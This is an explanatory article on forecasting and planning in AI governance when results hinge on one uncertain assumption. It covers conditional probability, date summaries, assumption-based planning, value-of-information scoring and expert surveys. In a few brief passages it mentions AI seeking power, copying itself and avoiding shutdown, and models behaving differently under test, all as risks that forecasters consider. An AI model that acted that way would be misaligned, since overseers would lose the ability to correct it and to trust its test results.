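# Forecasts and plans that rest on one uncertain assumption in AI governance

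## What it means for a forecast or plan to rest on one assumption

AI governance is the effort to steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on claims about the future, and many of those claims hold only if one uncertain thing happens. *AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is an example. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 only because the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down.

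That agreement is the plan's pivotal assumption. A pivotal assumption is the one assumption about an uncertain outcome or duration that, if wrong, would change a forecast's conclusion or a plan's actions. The plan also assumes that only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, but this is not pivotal because it is close to certain. The plan's assumed rate of economic growth for the 2030s is very uncertain, but it is not pivotal either, because a wrong guess would probably change the advice to governments very little.

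### Forecasts, scenarios, plans and commitments

Readers often mistake one kind of document for another, and then criticise it for the wrong failure.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation dramatically, arrives within five years. Events will show whether it does, but a single outcome is little evidence of whether 1 in 5 was a good estimate.

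A scenario is one detailed path through the future. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described how he and his co-authors wrote AI 2027, their 2025 story of a race to superintelligence. They tried to choose the main points they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would end up with. The full path is therefore much less probable than its main points, and a wrong detail does not refute the scenario. Other writers do not claim that their scenarios are likely. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that policy-makers can test the same policy against each.

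A plan is a proposal about what to do. The AI Futures Project's recommendation would not be false if the US and China never reached an agreement, because the project claimed only that an agreement was plausible enough to aim for. The useful objections are that the agreement is out of reach or that another course would do better. The 2040 in the title should not be read as a forecast, since the project's story gives 2030 as the date for a world in which the two governments don't intervene.

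A commitment is a promise about what someone will do if they observe something. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until it has tested safeguards. The company can make this promise without forecasting when or whether such a model will arrive, but it needs a test that would detect the capability and a reason to keep its word. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends that planners name triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. A planner who reassesses has promised nothing to anyone, so a trigger becomes a commitment only if the planner also states an action that others can hold them to.

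### Whether something happens, and for how long

An outcome assumption is about whether something happens, while a duration assumption is about when it happens or how long it lasts. *AI 2040* contains both, though the duration assumption is easy to miss. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to *AI 2040*, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the "linchpin" of the plan, which is the outcome assumption. He then asks how long such a regime would survive. The START and New START arms treaties he cites as precedents held for a few decades between them, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he also cites, lasted barely two years.

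Suppose a plan needs governments to sign an agreement that then lasts ten years. A planner gives the governments a 50% chance of signing, and gives the agreement a 40% chance of lasting ten years if they do. The chance that both happen is 20% (0.5 × 0.4), so counting only the chance of signing would overstate the plan's chances by a factor of two and a half.

Two plans can also share an outcome assumption but need it to hold for different lengths of time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its halt on dangerous AI development would last until work could proceed without catastrophic risk, which might take five years or fifty. A treaty that collapses after fifteen years could last long enough for the first plan but be useless for the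 second.

A forecaster can turn the question of how long an agreement will last into a yes-or-no question by fixing a date and asking, for example, whether the agreement will still hold on 1 January 2040. This makes the arithmetic easier, but it counts an agreement that fails in its second year the same as one that fails a month before the date. Where that difference matters, the forecaster needs to estimate the full distribution of possible durations.

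### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Write A for the assumption and Y for the result of interest. A conditional forecast, P(Y|A), is the probability of Y on the supposition that A holds. An unconditional forecast, P(Y), already weighs the cases in which A holds and those in which it does not. The law of total probability connects the two:

$$P(Y) = P(Y|A)\,P(A) + P(Y|\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

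As an invented example, let A be that the United States and China sign a verified agreement by the end of 2028, and let Y be that nobody has built superintelligence by the end of 2035. A forecaster puts P(A) at 0.5, P(Y|A) at 0.6 and P(Y|not A) at 0.1. Then

$$P(Y) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.35$$

Out of 100 possible futures, the governments sign in 50, and 30 of those reach the end of 2035 without superintelligence. In the other 50 they do not sign, and only 5 get that far, which makes a total of 35 out of 100.

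The common error is to report 0.6 as the forecast. It is an easy one to make, because someone who has worked for months on what follows from an agreement tends to drop the "if" when writing the summary. Reporting 0.6 amounts to setting P(A) at 1. A little algebra gives the size of the mistake:

$$P(Y|A) - P(Y) = P(\text{not }A) \times [P(Y|A) - P(Y|\text{not }A)]$$

Here, dropping the "if" creates an error of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points. The first factor measures how doubtful the assumption is, and the second measures how much the result depends on it. If either is near zero, the error is small. Some people make a smaller error in the opposite direction by multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 and stopping at 0.30, which treats a good outcome as impossible without an agreement.

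Professional forecasters can also leave the condition unclear. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters admitted they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for a government slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no such slowdown. They settled on forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which they consider more informative than guessing at every possible slowdown.

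That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves a step to the reader. One milestone in the update is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of reaching it by January 2030 on that condition. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that development does go at full speed, and a 30% chance of an automated coder by that date if it does not. The reader's unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. (The sum works on probabilities for a fixed date. Averaging the median dates of the two cases would not in general give the right median.)

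Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell much about whether a particular policy would change that chance. For that, the official needs at least two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

### The median, the mode and the 80% interval

A forecast of a date is a spread of probability over many dates, and people summarise it in different ways. The table below shows an invented forecast for an AI milestone.

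| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% (4% a year) | 76% |
| 2036–2050 | 12% | 88% |
| After 2050 | 12% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2030. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027, when the chance reaches 10%, to some time after 2050, when it reaches 90%.

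Forecasts of AI milestones are rarely symmetrical, because the event cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late or never. That long tail makes the median later than the mode, whereas the two would coincide in a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution. It also stretches the far end of the interval. If the forecaster moves six points from 2029 and six from 2030 into the last row, the median slips to 2032 while the mode stays at 2028. The forecaster has become noticeably more doubtful, but anyone who follows only the most likely year would see no change.

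Real forecasts have this shape. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Lifland's forecast for the automated coder, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is even more lopsided, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

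Newspapers have already published misleading stories by mixing up these summaries. AI 2027 was set in Kokotajlo's modal year at the time of writing, but his median had moved to 2028 before publication, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. When the group published longer forecasts some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer numbers of a different kind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) names the Guardian and the Washington Post among them. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030, so counting from 2027 makes the delay look a year longer than it was.

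Some of those newspapers used another number, the date the group's model produces when every input is set to its median. This date can differ a lot from the median of the model's simulated dates, because the model doesn't simply add its inputs together.

A single date is a poor guide for planning, whichever summary it comes from. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. An official who prepares only for the most likely term is unprepared for the other periods, which have a combined probability of 65%. Planners usually need to know the chance of arrival before a deadline in their plan, such as the date when a law takes effect.

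### The measurement behind many of the dates

Many recent forecasts start from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures it mainly on software and research tasks. In the January 2026 edition of its estimates, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. This means the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a little over five hours, not that it can work unattended for five hours. The estimate had a wide interval, from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Newer models have since gone well past 320 minutes.

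The AI Futures Project first used this trend to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Its next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The two milestones are separate because writing code and choosing which experiments are worth running are different skills, and AI may master them years apart.

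This forecast turned out to depend heavily on one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The time-horizon data may not be enough to determine the parameter's value. By its summer update, the AI Futures Project considered disagreement over this parameter a serious weakness, and it now gives most weight to a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers instead. The forecast therefore depends less on the old parameter and more on estimates of the speed-up, which come partly from surveys of AI companies' own staff.

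### The order of the work

Handling a pivotal assumption takes seven steps:

1. Find it, by changing the uncertain inputs one at a time and watching which of them changes the conclusion.
2. State it precisely enough that people who disagree now would agree later on whether it held.
3. Date it, with a probability for an outcome and a spread of dates or lengths for a duration.
4. Join the forecast that supposes the assumption with the forecast that supposes its failure, using the law of total probability.
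5. Test how far the result moves when the probability or the duration varies over the range that informed people defend.
6. Plan for the case in which the assumption fails as well as the case in which it holds, and name in advance the observations that would show which is happening.
7. Revise the numbers when those observations come in, and score the old ones.

When forecasters state an assumption precisely, they often find that it is two assumptions. A plan that relies on an agreement, for example, assumes both that the agreement will be reached and that it will last. The forecaster then has to go back and work out which of the two matters more.

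## Finding the assumption that carries the result

Few plans list the assumptions they depend on, so someone has to find them. RAND researchers developed a procedure for this around the end of the Cold War, when the US Army could no longer plan by extending current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the procedure into five steps. The first two find the assumptions that matter. The other three define signposts for watching an assumption, shaping actions to protect it, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

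### Listing the assumptions and testing them

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as any assertion about the future that a plan depends on. They deliberately made the definition apply whether or not the assertion is true, because people inside an organisation will insist that some of their judgments are facts.

Some assumptions are explicit because the planners wrote them down or a superior ordered the planners to adopt them. Implicit assumptions are harder to find. An analyst can look for them by asking what the world would have to be like for an organisation's plans to be the right choice. This works best on statements that reflect a real choice. For example, an army that stresses attack over defence is assuming a certain kind of war. A promise to train excellent soldiers doesn't help identify an assumption, because an army would make that promise whatever it expected.

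The planner then considers whether the plan would change significantly if each assumption were false. If it would, the assumption is important, or "load-bearing", the term Dewar used in his 2002 book on the method. The RAND team tried this on a draft Army doctrine and agreed with the doctrine's writers on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. One was that the Army would fight alongside allies. The Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but the doctrine would have stayed the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. Another, which was implicit, was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and without it the doctrine was in serious trouble.

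The second step keeps only the vulnerable assumptions, meaning those that a plausible event could make false within the plan's time horizon. Planners should ask what could happen rather than guess what will. To get experts to do this, the team told them to imagine waking from a thirty-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job was. People asked about changes they thought possible and relevant, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, and the team matched these changes against its list of assumptions.

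The first step needs people who know the organisation well, but Dewar and colleagues think outsiders are almost better for the second. They also warn against shortening the list too early. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Few planners would have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most likely way for that assumption to fail, and anyone shortening the list might well have removed it.

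### The negation test on a short plan

Suppose a government agency that tests AI models draws up this plan, to run from 2027 to the end of 2029:

1. Developers must notify the agency before they train any model above a set amount of computing power.
2. The agency tests each of these models for the ability to help make biological weapons, during the 60 days before public release.
3. A model that fails stays off the market until its developer has added safeguards that work.
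4. The agency hires forty testers, enough for the five developers it expects.

| Assumption | In the text? | If it is false | Could it fail by the end of 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About five developers will train such models | Yes | The agency hires more testers | Yes |
| The agency can find out how much computing power a developer used | No | Nobody can enforce line 1 | Hardly |
| Only models above the threshold are dangerous | No | Dangerous models go untested, and the plan needs another trigger | Yes, if developers get the same ability from less computing power |
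| A model does no serious harm before its public release | No | The tests come too late and must move to before the company's own use | Yes, if thieves steal it or staff misuse it |
| The tests reveal what a model can do | No | Lines 2 and 3 give false reassurance | Yes, if models behave differently under test |

The number of developers may well change, but the plan would still work with a larger budget. The plan depends on the agency's ability to measure computing power, but that is unlikely to change within three years. This leaves the assumptions about the threshold, the moment of release and the quality of the tests, none of which the plan mentions. A committee reviewing the plan would probably focus on the number of testers, forty, because it is stated explicitly.

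To test whether a plan depends on an assumption, a planner should consider a failure that could plausibly happen, such as tests that miss one dangerous model in ten. Almost any assumption looks essential if the planner imagines it failing completely. For example, no testing plan would work if the tests detected nothing. If the plan would still be worth having when tests miss one dangerous model in ten, but not when they miss one in two, it depends on the miss rate being below some figure in between, and the planner should write down that assumption.

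Intelligence agencies teach a similar exercise, the key assumptions check, which the US government handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes. Analysts write out their current judgment and list the premises that must be true for it to hold. For each premise, they ask how confident they are in it and why, what would undermine it, and whether it was once true but may no longer be.

The check works for forecasts as well as plans, because it needs only a judgment to start from. It also makes people explain why they are confident, which the RAND definition does not require. In the testing plan, an official who is sure that a model does no harm before release might trace that belief to a time when companies did little with an unreleased model except test it. The official would then have to ask whether that is still true. However, neither exercise ranks the assumptions that remain, and a long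 plan can leave a dozen.

### How far an answer would move the forecast

When a list of assumptions is too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, roughly the importance of each one multiplied by its chance of failing within the time horizon. A forecaster can similarly score each assumption by estimating how much the forecast would change if the assumption turned out to be true or false, then averaging the sizes of those changes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

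The earlier forecast for Y, no superintelligence by the end of 2035, was 0.35. Question A is whether the United States and China sign their agreement by the end of 2028. As before, the chance of a yes is 0.5. A yes would raise the probability of Y to 0.6, and a no would lower it to 0.1.

Question B is whether, by the same date, an AI accident will kill so many people that every major government bans large training runs. The forecaster gives this a 0.05 chance. A yes would raise the probability of Y to 0.9, and a no would lower it to about 0.32, because the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each answer, must be 0.35.

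The plain average of the changes is no use as a score. It is always zero for a consistent forecaster, since the rises and falls cancel. Squaring each change first avoids this:

$$\text{A: } 0.5 \times (0.6-0.35)^2 + 0.5 \times (0.1-0.35)^2 = 0.0625$$

$$\text{B: } 0.05 \times (0.9-0.35)^2 + 0.95 \times (0.32-0.35)^2 \approx 0.016$$

Question B is more dramatic, but its answer would tell the forecaster only about a quarter as much. Nineteen times out of twenty the answer is no, and the forecast barely moves. For any yes-or-no question the score simplifies to

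$$P(A)\,[1-P(A)]\,[P(Y|A)-P(Y|\text{not }A)]^2$$

The product of the first two factors is largest when the chance is 0.5 and approaches zero as the chance approaches 0 or 1. This is where the score differs from the RAND ranking by risk. An assumption with a 95% chance of failing carries a lot of risk, but the forecaster would learn little from its failure, and the planner should already be working on a different plan.

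A question can score high for its effect on the forecast even if no answer to it would change what anyone does. Suppose an official will fund an emergency programme as long as the chance of superintelligence by 2035 is above 20%, and the current estimate is 65%. The answer to question A would move the estimate to 40% or 90%, and the official would fund the programme in either case. A yes to question B, though unlikely, would cut the estimate to 10%, and the official would cancel the programme. Only question B matters for this decision, so someone with a plan to protect should check which answers would change the action as well as which would move the estimate.

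### Asking experts what would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a score of this kind to search for the questions whose answers would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Working for the Forecasting Research Institute, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

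Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the chance of extinction, defined as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewee then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best of these and gave a new estimate, assuming that event had happened. They repeated this for a later date, and usually for a third. This produced a conditional tree, a branching sequence of events with a revised chance of extinction along each branch.

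Even with the 10% floor, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the question writers sometimes loosened the conditions to make a yes more likely. The interviews yielded 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers chose a shortlist using those quick answers and rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts. In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts each answered a random selection, so only four to six of them saw any one question.

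To score a question c about an ultimate outcome U, a forecaster supplies P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), and the law of total probability gives P(U|not c). The value of information is then

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D[P(U|c),P(U)] + P(\text{not }c)\,D[P(U|\text{not }c),P(U)]$$

$$D[p,q] = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. McCaslin and colleagues report the score as a percentage of its maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain by learning for certain whether U happens. Question A above scores 23% and question B about 5%, the same order as with squared changes. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* includes a few lines of code for calculating the score.

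The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 16.8%. They also disagreed about which questions were informative:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
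| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, a panel of experts considers extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, spending on computing is high, experts find alignment very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

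Both groups found concrete harms informative, but only the experts put much weight on alignment, meaning whether an AI's goals match what its developers intend. A programme that watches for the events one group finds informative may therefore not change the other group's views.

The averages come from so few people that one answer can change them a lot. One superforecaster gave the lockout in the second row a 0.5% chance, but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about half a percent.

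The answer was not a mistake, and it shows a limit to the rule that rare events are less informative. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's 0.1% total risk came from futures where the lockout had happened. When an outcome is very rare, an improbable event can account for much of its risk. The squared measure would have scored the same answer at only 5%, because it gives little weight to a change from one small probability to another. The logarithmic score is better for outcomes this rare.

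McCaslin and colleagues also had superforecasters score the informativeness of ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant. Questions about AI playing chess or making films scored close to zero.

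The factor of nine probably overstates the advantage of the interviews. Most of the interview questions reached the survey because they scored well in the filtering round, where the same superforecasters were among the judges. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity instead, and platforms don't try to find informative questions. The result is still useful to anyone who picks indicators from a list of popular ones, but it doesn't show that a typical interview produces a question nine times better.

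The ranking in the table is tentative because no difference between the average scores of any two interview questions was statistically significant. The researchers know of little evidence that people can forecast decades ahead, or that conditional forecasts are accurate at all. Several forecasters at first gave answers implying that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. Nearly all the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of opinion. The process was also expensive, so for most purposes the researchers would write only one or two questions per interview.

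### A disagreement that the best questions barely touched

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a disagreement about a forecast could be traced to one assumption that events would soon settle. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were sceptical. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts most. Most of these questions would be resolved by 2030.

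The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the debate. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The worried group would relax somewhat if several more years passed without one. The researchers expected the answer to one of these top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

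The low figure is partly due to the search being limited to questions due by 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and no question due by 2030 can settle a difference like that. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A forecaster who looks only for assumptions that events will soon test may miss the one the result depends on.

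A version of the study has since appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). *Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion from the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two sides again differed mainly in their beliefs about cause and effect, and only secondarily in their moral values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but mapping their arguments takes far less effort than months of structured debate.

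When two people organise a problem differently, scoring both on one shared list of questions can hide why they disagree. *The promise of conditional forecasting* suggests that each person should build a tree and then put probabilities on the other's. They can then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is or about what would follow from it. More evidence about the event might narrow a disagreement about its likelihood, but they could disagree about its consequences just as much after it happened.

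It is too early to tell from either project whose judgment was better. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions have 2030 deadlines, and the conditional-tree questions in the main survey all have deadlines of 2030 or later. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as yes at any time before the deadline, but as no only once the deadline passes. Scoring the two groups before then on only the settled questions will therefore favour whichever group gave the higher probabilities.

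## Stating the condition and asking for forecasts under it

Once a forecaster has found the assumption that a result depends on, other people may want to make forecasts under it, so the assumption needs a fixed meaning. Two people who give different probabilities for an outcome "if AI automates research" may disagree about the future, or they may only have interpreted the condition differently.

### What a usable condition contains

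A usable condition has a definition that a stranger could apply, a date, a judge, and a rule for what happens to the forecasts if the condition never comes about. "If the United States and China reach an agreement on AI" has none of these. A better version would be:

> By 31 December 2028, the American and Chinese governments have both signed a published agreement that limits the computing power either country may use to train an AI model and lets foreign inspectors visit data centres in both countries. Three arms-control scholars, named in advance, decide by majority before 31 January 2029 whether this has happened. If they decide it has not, all forecasts made under the condition lapse.

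This wording excludes a hotline for AI accidents, a joint statement of principles and a secret agreement. It includes a treaty that the American president has signed but the Senate has not ratified, which may surprise some readers. An easy way to find such surprises is to write down half a dozen borderline cases and see whether two people who had no part in the drafting sort them the same way.

Where an organisation already publishes a suitable measurement, the judge only has to look it up. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when a model's 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark would first reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

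Nobody publishes a comparable measurement for AGI, so the institute asked whether more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The forecast is therefore partly about opinion, since a panelist might expect AGI in 2045 but think that colleagues will take another five years to admit it.

The survey defined AGI unusually precisely, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. However, a footnote to the institute's summary defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Someone using the footnote's definition could reasonably give a different date.

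Panelists can judge whether something has happened, but the share who vote for an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) made this criticism of a question that asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. Suppose a respondent sees a 51% chance that one scenario will be so obviously right that everyone chooses it, and a 49% chance that nobody will. The respondent could answer 51%, which is the average share, or 100%, which is the more likely one. The institute later reworded its report to present the answers as expected shares of panelists. Its 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

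A conditional forecast is usually cancelled if its condition fails, because there is no outcome to compare it with. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, likewise refund the buyer. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, on condition that Dynomight gives up the pseudonym. A buyer who pays $0.12 gets it back if Dynomight keeps the pseudonym. If Dynomight gives it up, the contract pays $1 if Dynomight has come out against aspartame and nothing otherwise.

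### A date that leaves out a fifth of the futures

In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050. That date sets aside the remaining 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. Anyone who reads only that "experts expect AGI by 2050" will take it to mean an even chance by then, which is too high.

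| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| The end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Each figure in the last column is the one beside it multiplied by 0.8. The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that date at 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median date of 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is about 40%. These results are approximate because each combines the median answers to two separate questions, and those answers may come from different people.

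A forecaster who thought agreement before 2100 was only 45% likely could still answer "2050" to the second question, but would have no unconditional median date this century.

The AI Futures Project excludes futures with a slowdown by assuming that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". On that condition, in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. No one is appointed to judge whether the condition is met, and it would be hard to appoint someone. For example, it is unclear whether a company that delays a training run by three weeks to fix its security is still going as fast as is feasible. The project also doesn't give the condition a probability like the panel's 80%.

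The condition probably makes less difference to Kokotajlo's date than to Lifland's, because governments had only fifteen months to intervene before November 2027 but more than three years before January 2030. The panel's 2050 can't be compared with either date without adjustment, because it uses a different milestone and a different condition.

### Asking people to suppose a test result

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to suppose particular test results and forecast what would follow. The experts had done technical research in AI or had experience forecasting it, but METR does not consider them representative of the field. The superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or had been highly accurate on a public forecasting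 platform.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for the same performance, effective compute has quadrupled. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

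No single benchmark can fairly compare models of very different ability, so the survey's definition relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to estimate the models' relative economic value. METR still found signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

Participants first forecast the acceleration without any condition, and then assuming that AI systems had reached various levels of research ability by 2027.

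| Supposition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

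The percentages are medians. RE-Bench changed people's forecasts so little mainly because many already expected AI to pass human level on it by 2027. One participant also doubted that it captures novelty and open-ended planning, which seem important for speeding up research a lot. The month-long projects changed the superforecasters' forecasts much more. METR sees this as partial support for the idea that the length of task an AI can complete predicts its ability to automate research, though the projects and the benchmark may differ in other ways that mattered to the forecasters.

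Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the part of effective compute most likely to accelerate. They thought the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much.

The survey then asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when asked to suppose a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the gap between them didn't close.

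The participants' written explanations suggest why the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention. Researchers could separate these disagreements in a larger survey by asking for the probability of AGI given the acceleration, and then the probability of each event given AGI.

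METR calls the results only suggestive. With eighteen participants, a few answers can move a median a long way, and on several questions the answers differed by factors of hundreds or more.

### Checking that the numbers fit together

A forecaster who gives P(A), P(Y|A), P(Y|not A) and P(Y) separately can use the last number as a check, because the law of total probability determines it from the other three.

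Suppose an official puts the chance that her country will license AI developers by the end of 2028 at 35%. She then gives the governing party a 40% chance of winning the next election, and puts the chance of a licensing law at 50% if it wins and 10% if it loses. Together these imply

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

The official's answers differ by nine points, so at least one of them is wrong, but she can't tell which from the arithmetic. She may have been careless about the 35%, or she may have forgotten when she wrote down the 10% that the opposition has also promised a law. She should reconsider all four numbers before replacing any of them.

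*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a forecaster who starts at 10% for some outcome and arrives at 13% after thinking through a related event. The paper's method of scoring questions does not require the two numbers to match. If considering an event changes someone's forecast, that suggests the event is informative.

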